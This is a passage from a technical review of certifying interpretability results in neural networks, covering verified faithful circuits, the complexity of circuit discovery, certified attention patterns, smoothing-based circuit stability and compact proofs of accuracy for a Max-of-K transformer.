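Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, though solvers are often fast in practice. Finding the blocking sets takes more computation. The algorithm tests sets of one component, then two, then three. A network of 34 components has 6,579 such sets, and one of 72 has 62,268. After each round, the size of the minimum hitting set is a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. If the verifier can certify that hitting set, it is the smallest faithful circuit.

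### How realistic is recombination?

The recombination condition fails in almost any network with more than one layer, because earlier layers determine later ones. Suppose a mixture combines the first-layer values from input a with the second-layer values from input b. Any input that produces those first-layer values also produces a's second-layer values, so the mixture is reachable only if a and b give the same second layer. For this to hold for every pair of inputs, the second layer must be constant across the domain. All four networks in the experiments below have prunable components in successive layers, and Hadad and colleagues report no check of the condition.

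The XOR network also violates it, since v₂ always equals v₃. When discarded components take their values from any other input, the circuit v₁ is still faithful because both members of each discarded pair come from the same input and cancel. Adding v₂ breaks the circuit, because v₂ and v₃ now come from different inputs. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so the blocking-set algorithm records five blocking sets of one component each. Their hitting set is v₁ to v₅, which passes verification, and the algorithm wrongly returns these five components as the smallest possible circuit, even though v₁ alone is faithful.

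The certified tolerance still holds, because the verifier proves it directly for the circuit the search returns. Only the claims about minimality depend on recombination.

A stricter test would restore monotonicity. It would let each discarded component take any value in an interval, independently of the others, and compute the intervals layer by layer to cover everything these combinations of values can produce. Fewer circuits would pass. In the XOR network, only circuits that keep v₁ to v₅ would pass, so five really would be the minimum.

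The stricter test would also penalise circuits for combinations of activations that never occur. Ordinary patching already raises this concern. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across a wide range of methods, patched activations often fall outside the network's natural distribution. They can activate hidden pathways, which may make an incorrect explanation look right. In the example with ReLU(k + r − 1), the path through r matters only when k and r come from different inputs.

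### Results for input-robustness

Hadad and colleagues tested four image networks. Three are classifiers, one each for small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images. The components of the digit network are 34 neurons, though one table in the paper lists 31. In the other networks, the components are filters, each of which responds to one small pattern wherever it appears in the image.

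Each circuit had to cover a batch of three images, which for the classifiers all came from the same class. There were 100 batches per network, or 129 for traffic signs. The domain Z consists of all images that differ from one of the three by at most ε in every pixel. For comparison, the same greedy search was run with zero patching but checked the tolerance only on the three images. The table gives average sizes and times.

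| Network | Components | ε | δ | Size when sampled | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size when certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

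All the certified circuits are robust by construction. On CIFAR-10, the proof required fewer than three extra filters on average, but the search took about 3,000 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for sampling.

The comparison understates how well sampling can work. Three images is a small sample, and a greedy search removes components until the error on those images is close to the limit, so a small change to a pixel can push the error over the limit. Testing a few hundred perturbed copies of each image would probably have caught many of the failures. The share of robust circuits also depends strongly on ε. For TaxiNet, it falls from 62.2% at ε = 0.001 to 2.0% at ε = 0.01.

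Larger regions need larger circuits. At ε = 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified ones kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average. For TaxiNet at ε = 0.01, they kept an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters, so they barely simplified the network. Some of this growth may come from queries that timed out, but a circuit also has to reproduce more behaviour over a larger region.

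The tolerances are also loose. Changing one logit by 2 multiplies that class's odds by up to 7.4, and changing it by 5, by up to 148. For the classifiers, the certificate limits only the correct class's logit, so the circuit may still pick a different class from the network. Hadad and colleagues tried two other measures on MNIST. Keeping all ten logits within 4 of the originals took 28.1 neurons. Keeping the correct class ahead of the original runner-up by at least half the original margin took 12.0, but this doesn't prevent a third class from scoring higher than both.

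### Results for patching-robustness

Hadad and colleagues also ran the search with zero patching, mean patching and certified patching-robustness, and checked all the circuits against the certified criterion.

| Network | ε | δ | Robust circuits, zero patching | Robust circuits, mean patching | Size when certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
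| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

The percentages leave out circuits whose check timed out. That was 31% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 12% on MNIST.

On MNIST, the certified circuits can be smaller than those from zero patching, which kept 20.0 neurons on average, even though the certified guarantee is stronger. This is because the replacement values come from images within ε of the image the circuit is processing, so the discarded neurons keep nearly the values they had. If ε were zero, each discarded component would keep its exact value, and every circuit would pass, including an empty one. The certified MNIST circuits shrink to 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 and grow to 23.2 at ε = 0.05. In a related experiment, one search returned an empty circuit,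 which Hadad and colleagues excluded.

These certificates therefore cover small variations in the discarded parts but not the loss of the information those parts carry. The definition also allows Z to contain images of other classes, which would be a much harder test. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. Replacement values from distant images would remove more of the information but also create less natural mixtures of activations.

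The related experiment tested minimality with both guarantees at once on 50 individual MNIST images, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. The hitting set was never larger than the greedy circuit, and in some runs they were the same size. Hadad and colleagues take this as agreement with their theory. The evidence would be stronger if they had shown that faithfulness is monotonic for these networks, because the two methods also agree in the XOR network, where both give five components instead of one.

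### How far the method reaches

Certification starts again for every region. On CIFAR-10, circuits for 100 batches take about 83 hours if the searches run one after another, and they cover small neighbourhoods of 300 images. Circuits for two batches of the same class may contain different filters, so the certificates don't add up to an explanation of how the network recognises that class. (*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies something else, that a circuit stays the same when its dataset changes slightly.)

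Hadad and colleagues reply that their method will scale further as verifiers improve. This is plausible for running time, because the search can use any verifier. But Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in their report on the 2026 competition, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. Even with a faster verifier, circuits for larger regions will be large if the network uses most of its components there.

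In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reached a larger scale by changing the model. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, in a transformer the size of GPT-2 small. Somani first searched for circuits in the usual way, with zero patching, and tested them on new prompts. A circuit for the similar task of choosing a closing bracket fitted all the prompts used to select it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones. A second search, with more prompts, found a circuit that failed on 1 of 256. A third found one that passed all 512 new prompts, but it used all 144 attention heads.

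Somani then built a circuit that a solver could check, replacing softmax and GELU with piecewise linear functions and removing normalisation. The search had selected two heads for the quotation task, and Somani replaced their attention patterns with short symbolic programs. Somani later dropped one of these heads, and the final quotation mark circuit has three connections. A solver proved in 67 seconds that this circuit makes the right choice on 1,280 listed prompts, even when every entry of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

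As Somani acknowledges, running the circuit on each of the 1,280 prompts would also show whether it chooses correctly on them, so the solver's main contribution is the guarantee about perturbations. Neither result transfers to the unmodified model. Before the symbolic programs were inserted, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both selected heads removed, so the parts outside the proposed mechanism could do most of the task by themselves.

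### How hard is circuit discovery in general?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how the computation needed to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons grows with network size. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some circuit with at most u neurons gives the same output as the network on a single input when everything else is removed. Checking a proposed circuit takes polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm finds one for every network unless P = NP.

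If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is a harder class. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that it doesn't fail on any input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail on other inputs.

Under standard assumptions, the problem stays intractable even when the network's depth, its largest weight and the size of the requested circuit are all small. Polynomial-time algorithms also can't guarantee a circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

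Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are easy to find, however. If we remove the neurons in a fixed order, the circuit is faithful at the start and unfaithful once all of them are gone, so at some point removing one neuron must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. A binary search finds such a neuron after a few tests. The circuit at that point may still contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular discovery methods, which remove one component at a time, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones.

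These results rule out a fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every network, but not certifying a circuit that someone has already found. They concern worst cases, so trained networks might still have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. For single-input problems, they suggest translating the search into a logical formula and using existing solvers, which often handle large formulas well.

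Their definitions require the circuit's output to equal the network's, and they leave approximate agreement, such as agreement within a tolerance δ, to future work. They also leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size for a single input. A greedy pass would find one if faithfulness were monotonic, but it isn't with zero patching.

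## What do certificates of attention patterns and circuit stability prove?

Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's. Two other papers from 2026 certify different properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) aims to prove that an attention head keeps attending to the same tokens when its input changes slightly. *Certified Circuits* aims to prove that a circuit discovery program keeps choosing the same components when somebody edits its dataset. Neither certificate bounds how much the output changes when someone removes the rest of the network.

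### Three properties of an attention head

Zhang and colleagues certify three properties of the weights that an attention head gives to the token positions:

- The head's target, the token with the largest weight, stays the same.
- A chosen set of tokens keeps at least a stated share of the weight, such as 0.2. This share is the attention mass.
- The entropy, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention, stays within a computed range.

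The input domain is a small region around one prompt. The model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and every entry of every embedding may vary by up to ε. People call this region a ball of radius ε, although it is shaped like a box.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Attention scores multiply two vectors that both depend on the perturbed embeddings. Ordinary zonotopes, such as those in VeryDiff, only add noise terms between −1 and 1, so they can't represent these products exactly. They are also always convex and symmetric about their centre, as *Out of the Shadows* (2025) notes. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of noise terms, so it can represent a curve such as the set of points (α, α²), which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose in a larger shape.

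Suppose two tokens have attention scores of α² + 0.5 and α², so the first score is always 0.5 higher. An ordinary zonotope replaces each α² with 0.5 plus half of a new noise term. If the two new terms are unrelated, the computed difference ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, which doesn't prove that the first score is higher. A polynomial zonotope keeps α² in both scores, so the squares cancel and the difference is exactly 0.5.

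Functions that aren't polynomials need an approximation. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) approximates each neuron's activation function with a quadratic and adds the range of the approximation error to the result, because the computed set could otherwise miss real outputs.

To certify that a target token gets the most attention, Zhang and colleagues need only compare attention scores, because softmax gives the largest weight to the highest score. They write a rival token's score minus the target's as a polynomial and replace each term with its largest possible value. If the difference is −1 + 0.3α₁ + 0.4α₂² − 0.2α₁α₂, with each α between −1 and 1, it is at most −1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the rival's score is always below the target's. GPT-2 normalises its embeddings before computing scores, which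 adds another error term.

### Using the fact that the weights sum to one

Attention mass and entropy depend on the weights themselves. Separate ranges for each weight allow combinations that can't occur, because a real head has to take weight from one token to give it to another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three tokens:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
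| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Attention weights must sum to 1, and the lowest weights in the ranges already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Token 1 leads by 0.2. The ranges alone don't guarantee this lead, because they allow tokens 1 and 2 to both have a weight of 0.5.

The example is extreme, but the same reasoning works when the weights can vary. Suppose the lowest possible weights for three tokens are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. Because the weights sum to 1, only 0.15 is left to distribute. Token 2 can reach at most 0.40, so token 1 stays ahead even if the separate range for token 2 extends to 0.45.

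The constraint also tightens bounds on a layer's output. In a two-layer transformer with eight dimensions, it narrowed the average output range from 1.10 to 0.70 at radius 0.01, and from 4,481 to 656 at radius 0.1. Adding a constraint from layer normalisation reduced the range at radius 0.1 to 7.6. The layer normalisation constraint limits the size of normalised entries for every possible input, so a bound that depends on it contains little information about the particular prompt. In a larger test model with 265,000 parameters, the range was about 233 at radius 0.01 and 234 at radius 0.1.

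### Two heads with the same label

In the IOI circuit, heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small (heads 1 and 10 in the first layer, numbered 0) are labelled duplicate-token heads, meaning heads that attend from the second mention of a name back to the first. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify the two heads' targets at the second mention in 60 prompts.

| Radius | Head 0.1 certified | Head 0.10 certified |
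|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 95% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

A failed certificate doesn't prove that the target changes, but most uncertified targets here probably do change. In a broader test of GPT-2's first layer at radius 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of targets, and a search found no counterexamples for 72.7%, so few of the uncertified targets can be stable.

Head 0.10 behaved as labelled on all 60 unperturbed prompts and head 0.1 on only 36, so Zhang and colleagues overstate when they describe the difference between the heads as invisible from inspecting single inputs. The certificates also show that even where head 0.1 behaves as labelled, the margin in favour of its target is nearly always too small to certify.

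A stable target also doesn't mean that a head is important. Heads 0.3 and 0.4, which don't have the duplicate-token label, were jointly certified on all 60 prompts at radius 0.001. A head that always attended to the first token would be certified just as often.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1,218-parameter transformer with two attention heads to find a marked token, and the less stable head proved more useful under attack. They certified that head's target in 72% of cases at radius 0.02, compared with 97% for the more stable head. Removing either head left accuracy on ordinary inputs at 100%. Under attack at the same radius, accuracy fell to 90% without the less stable head but stayed at 100% without the more stable one.

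### Carrying the bounds through depth

Passing polynomial zonotopes through one layer after another adds approximation errors at every step. By GPT-2's second layer, this approach certified no targets at all. Zhang and colleagues instead linearise all the layers below the head at once, around the original prompt. For each token, the activations that reach the head are then

f(x₀) + ε(α₁J₁ + … + α_K J_K) + α_rem r.

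Here f(x₀) is the activation vector for the original prompt, and each J is a column of the derivative, showing the effect of changing one embedding entry. The method keeps the largest columns, 128 of 6,144 for GPT-2 small. The vector r has to cover the dropped columns and the linearisation error.

With this change, the method certified 47.9% of targets in the second layer of GPT-2 small at radius 0.001, and the search found no counterexample for 78.1%. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, it certified 41.1% at radius 0.0005, and the search found no counterexample for 90.9%. At radius 0.001, it certified 13.5%. The test used three texts, and each took about 45 minutes.

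### Are these certificates sound?

For targets in the first layer, the bound comes from formulas alone, but for deeper layers it depends on sampling. Bounding the linearisation error there requires the largest change in the derivative anywhere in the ball, which is too hard to compute tightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the change at 30 points, take the largest value and multiply it by a safety factor. The result is an estimate, and 30 points in 6,144 dimensions can easily miss the worst case.

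Zhang and colleagues originally used a safety factor of 1.5. In a related test, they used it to certify that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same, and attacks found counterexamples to two of the certificates. They then raised the factor to 2, and their attacks found no counterexample to any output certificate across 150 texts at three radii each. Because they chose the new factor to remove the known failures, this result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The larger factor also lowered the share of GPT-2 predictions certified at the largest radius from 54% to 40%.

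Zhang and colleagues argue that soundness is safe because a proven bound exists and is always larger than the sampled estimate, but a number below a proven upper limit need not be an upper limit itself. The proven bound is also far too large to replace the estimate. In one four-layer test model, the bound was about 125 and the estimate was 0.061.

The formula also misses some leftover errors. It multiplies the whole vector r by a single number, α_rem, so it only covers errors that are multiples of r. If r = (0.1, 0.1), an error of (0.1, −0.1) respects the limit on each entry but lies outside the computed set. Giving each entry its own noise term would fix this, but the terms would no longer cancel when the method subtracts one score from another.

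Some of the reported rates are impossible for a sound method. The share of cases that survive attack is an upper limit on the share that anyone can correctly certify. In the last layer of the four-layer model, the method certified 85% of targets at radius 0.005, but only 80% survived. The conflict is larger for attention mass in GPT-2's first layer:

| Radius | Certified attention mass | Survived attack |
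|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.4% | 89.0% |
| 0.002 | 94.2% | 76.2% |
| 0.005 | 85.4% | 44.8% |

Any perturbation that breaks a certified property disproves the certificate, even if, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the attacks find perturbations that random sampling misses. The certified entropy ranges in the same test are also narrower on average than the ranges the attacks produced. Unless the two rows measure different things, the program is unsound for mass and entropy in GPT-2. The comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10 uses the separate calculation for targets, where the GPT-2 results show no such conflict.

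### What a ball of embeddings contains

Users can change a prompt only by replacing whole tokens, and the ball may not contain any other real token. Zhang and colleagues checked this for BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. Among its 30,522 tokens, the closest two differ by 0.030 in at least one entry of their embeddings, and a typical token differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.106. At the radii they use, 0.001 and 0.002, the ball therefore contains only one real prompt, the original, and running the model once is enough to show where a head attends on it.

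The certificates cover attackers who can edit embeddings directly, and prompt tuning, which replaces tokens with learned vectors. They could also be useful inside a simplified network if the ball were centered on a head's own input instead of on the embeddings. If discarding some components then moved that input by less than ε, the certificate would show that the head keeps its target.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a domain that contains real text, made up of five paraphrases of equal length and blends of their embeddings. It was up to 3,500 times wider than the ball. Across three groups of paraphrases, they certified 43% to 57% of targets for one of BERT-tiny's first-layer heads and 0% to 57% for the other. Anyone can check the five texts directly, so the proof adds only the blends, which don't correspond to text. Covering all the ways to rephrase a sentence would need a different kind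 of domain.

### Certifying the choice of components

*Certified Circuits* addresses uncertainty about which components belong in a circuit. A circuit discovery program takes a dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and returns the components that seem responsible for recognising them. Replacing a few photographs can change the returned components considerably, which suggests that some of them reflect the particular photographs more than the concept of a crocodile.

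The paper's method is a form of randomised smoothing, which runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and takes a vote. It deletes each example with probability p, runs the discovery program on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the component appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and as out if it is absent from more than a share τ. It abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the circuit.

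Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of smoothing for sequences in *RS-Del*, mainly to protect malware detectors from attackers who edit a file. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one element of the sequence, and here an element is one example in the dataset.

The proof has a simple core. Suppose two datasets differ by r edits. With probability at least pʳ, a random sample omits every example affected by the edits, and what remains comes from the part that the datasets share. A component's share of the votes can therefore differ between the datasets by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, which gives the certified radius

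r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Random deletions also protect against insertions and replacements, because deleting the new example removes its influence. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the usual settings for images, one edit can lower a share from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst. Two edits could lower it to 0.31, so the radius is 1. The method estimates the shares from samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

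### A majority is not the same as a place in the circuit

*Certified Circuits* states that the certified circuit remains unchanged after any r edits, but its proof only rules out a change from a majority for including a component to a majority against it, or the reverse. If the share in favor of including a component fell from 0.95 to 0.55, it would still be a majority, but it would no longer pass the threshold of 0.95, so the method would abstain and drop the component from the circuit.

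A component needs a larger margin to be guaranteed to stay in the circuit. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95, the certified radius is 59 edits. But even if a component appears in every sampled circuit, its inclusion probability is guaranteed to stay above 0.95 for only five edits.

The large radii reported for GPT-2, between 42 and 59 on two of its three tasks, were computed with p = 0.99 on datasets of 100 prompts, so a sample contains one prompt on average and none about 37% of the time. A component can then get 85% of the votes only if the program also selects it from an empty dataset, or if the program redraws empty samples, which changes the probabilities in the proof. A radius of 50 also means that a component keeps its majority even if someone replaces half the prompts with anything, including prompts for another task, so the component may have little to do with the original task.

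### Smaller circuits with higher accuracy

The experiments compare certified circuits with the circuits that the same discovery programs ordinarily produce. ResNet-101 is an image classifier, and ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because such classifiers mislabel them. Each circuit has the size at which it was most accurate.

| Model and test | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of ordinary circuit | Accuracy of certified circuit | Components kept, ordinary | Components kept, certified |
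|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, year ranges | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The method takes little extra computation for images because the program can score each image once and reuse the scores. Using 1,000 samples took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary circuit. Keeping every component with more than half the votes gave lower accuracy than the strict threshold, so the gains don't come from averaging alone. On a vision transformer, however, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy.

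*Certified Circuits* finds a separate circuit for each image class and measures its accuracy only on images of that class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The high accuracies may therefore come partly from removing the components that support other classes.

### From stability to output error

The ImageNet-A result shows that a stable circuit can behave very differently from the original network. The circuits are right on 94% of the images and the full model on 7%, so discarding components changes the answer on at least 87% of them. The circuits may be useful for classification, but they are a poor account of what the full model does. The stability proof doesn't depend on the network's output. If a discovery program returned the same ten neurons for every dataset, those neurons would win every vote, even if a network with only those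 neurons answered at random.

Attention certificates are closer to an error bound. Suppose a sound certificate shows that one token always gets at least a share m of a head's weight, and no two of the vectors the head averages are more than D apart. Replacing the head's output with that token's vector then causes an error of at most (1 − m)D. With D = 2, the bound is 0.1 for m = 0.95 but 1.6 for m = 0.2, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues often use. If the certificate shows only which of eight tokens gets the most weight, that token is guaranteed just over an eighth of the weight, and the bound is 1.75.

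This bound covers one simplified head. A bound on the network's output would also have to account for how later layers amplify the error and for every other component left out of the explanation.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* measures the effects of such interventions as an average score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and computes a confidence interval for that score. The interval stays valid even if researchers watch the results as they arrive or direct more tests towards suspected failures. Someone could instead limit the worst case by giving a stable circuit to a verifier, as Hadad and colleagues do with their circuits, but ResNet-101 and GPT-2 are far larger than the networks they tested.

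## Can an explanation shorten a proof about the whole model?

Hadad and colleagues rely entirely on a general-purpose verifier to certify a circuit, and it would work the same way on a circuit that nobody understood. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the explanation in the proof itself. They prove statements about the whole original network and consider an explanation good if it makes such a proof short and its conclusion strong.

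The statements have the form

accuracy of the model ≥ b,

where the accuracy is an average over a domain of equally likely inputs. Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the weights and outputs b. The other is a mathematical argument, which people write once, that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The program is therefore sound in the earlier sense, with a lower limit on accuracy in place of an upper limit on error.

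Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program's run, because a written record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof. The time people spend studying the network doesn't count towards the length. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy.

Some proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy require no understanding of how the model works. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long. A lower bound of 0% requires no work. Running the model on half the inputs proves a lower bound of about 50% if the model is nearly always right. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross described to Filan the hypothesis that an explanation makes it possible to improve on this trade-off between the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

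### A transformer that picks the largest number

The test case, Max-of-K, is a transformer that reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP, no normalisation and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies for K = 4, each from a different random seed. On average, they gave the correct answer for 99.92% of inputs.

Three 64-by-64 matrices describe nearly everything the model does. The score matrix gives the attention score that each number receives for each possible last number in the sequence. The output matrix shows how attending to a number changes the 64 logits. The direct path shows how the last number changes the logits without going through attention. A number's position in the sequence has only a small effect.

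The mechanism is simple. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of the last number, so its weight grows by a factor of about 3.4. For the input 50, 45, 45, 45, the 50 gets over 99% of the attention. For 50, 49, 49, 49, it gets only about 53%. The output matrix then copies whatever the head attends to, because attending to a number raises that number's own logit the most. (Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but fewer than 0.02% of inputs contain only such numbers.)

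### A proof that uses the structure of attention

There are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs with four numbers, and checking all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average.

Take an input whose largest number is m, and compare m's logit with that of a wrong answer w. Let s be the amount by which the direct path favours w over m, and dᵢ the amount by which attending to the i-th number does. If the attention weights are proportional to p₁, …, p₄, the total advantage of w is

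s + (p₁d₁ + … + p₄d₄) ÷ (p₁ + … + p₄).

Since the p's are positive, this is negative exactly when the sum of the four terms pᵢ(s + dᵢ) is negative. Each number in the input has its own term, if we ignore the small effect of position. Because s and the p's depend on the last number, we compare only inputs that end in 30. The sum for the input 50, 20, 10, 30 is then the average of the sums for 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 10, 10, 30. If the model is right on both of these, it is also right on the original.

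The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To account for position, it assumes the least favourable order. If n choices of the third number pass, the program counts as correct every input that fills the remaining places using only those n numbers.

The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and on average it proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. That leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified, although a typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

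The saving in computation grows quickly with K. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves that the model's accuracy is at least 88.4%.

### Low-rank parts and bounded remainders

A proof that takes less than cubic time can't check every combination of three numbers. It has to treat all the smaller numbers together, using the worst value any of them could have. This works only if they are well below the largest number, since otherwise they get too much attention. The program therefore doesn't certify inputs where a smaller number is too close to the largest. If it required a gap of at least 6, for example, it could certify at most (59/64)⁴ ≈ 72% of inputs, even if every other step were exact. The basic version of this proof reaches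 70.2%.

The program loses accuracy partly because it finds the worst value of each term separately. As with interval bounds, the loss occurs when two terms depend on the same number and would partly cancel. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising, so that the shared part cancels. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

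The next saving comes from the score matrix, A. It is the product of four matrices of weights, and multiplying them out becomes expensive for large vocabularies. The largest singular value of A is about 7,800 and the second largest about 13, so one pattern (larger numbers get higher scores) accounts for nearly all of it. The program writes A = L + R, where L is a low-rank part that it computes exactly and R is the remainder. If the last number is q, the largest number m leads a smaller number j in attention score by

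A_qm − A_qj = (L_qm − L_qj) + (R_qm − R_qj) ≥ (L_qm − L_qj) − ρ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the difference between any two entries in the same row of R. The program subtracts ρ from each lead and computes the smallest share p of the attention that m could then receive. Leaving out the small position terms, the advantage of any wrong answer is at most

s_max + p·d_m + (1 − p)·d_max.

The first term is the largest advantage the direct path can give a wrong answer. The number d_m is the advantage a wrong answer gets when the head attends to m, and it is negative if copying works. The number d_max is the largest advantage a wrong answer could get when the head attends to a smaller number. The program counts the input as correct only if the total is negative. A larger ρ lowers p, which moves weight from the term that helps the right answer to the term that can hurt it.

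Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The proof replaces a discarded part with the most harmful values it could have, instead of the zero or mean used in ordinary patching.

The bound depends heavily on how the program finds ρ. The table compares several methods on one model. On this scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, so the last column shows how much larger one number must be than another before the proof guarantees that it gets more attention.

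| Method of bounding the remainder | ρ | Difference needed between two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four factors and inspect the result | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out three factors, bound the last product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each factor, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Bound every product without multiplying anything out | 97 | 14 |
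| Frobenius norm of each factor, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last method is useless here because it requires a difference of more than 63, and no two numbers in the vocabulary are that far apart. Even a required difference of 14 limits the provable accuracy to about 40%.

Gross and colleagues combined such choices into 102 proof strategies. These are the average results of some of them over the 151 models:

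| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Below cubic, all matrices multiplied out | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank scores, remainder bounded by singular values | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, remainder bounded by singular values | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
| Low-rank scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
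| Low-rank scores, no factors of the remainder multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The bound of 0.0003% covers about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The low-rank strategies save almost no computation in models this small, and two of them take more operations than the version that multiplies everything out. Their advantage is that their computation grows more slowly with model size.

The quality of the explanation also matters when the type of proof stays the same. Among strategies that treat the score matrix as a single pattern, the bound was generally tighter for models where the matrix's first singular value was larger relative to its second. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this ratio explained about 41% of the variation. Gross and colleagues never found a way to bound the output matrix with little compute. They know that the matrix copies, but not how its factors produce the copying,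 so all their proofs still multiply those factors together.

### Structureless noise

The factors of the remainder look like random noise, and their product is small because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The proofs can't use this cancellation unless they establish it. For a product of two matrices F and G, the rule behind the second and fifth rows of the table of methods is

largest difference within row r of FG ≤ |F_r1|·g₁ + |F_r2|·g₂ + …,

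where g_k is the largest difference within row k of G. The absolute values mean that every term counts at full size and in the harmful direction.

Adding 32 terms of size 1 with random signs typically gives a total of about 6, but the worst case is 32. If the result goes into another matrix of this kind, the gap between typical and worst case grows again. In the table, bounding every product by its worst case gives a ρ about 50 times the true value. Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise" and regard it as the main obstacle to short proofs. The composition rule for network layers has the same weakness.

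Better explanations may not solve the problem. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases nobody could give a short, understandable reason why the errors cancel. In those cases, the only way to prove that they cancel would be to do the full computation.

### An MLP that approximates an integral

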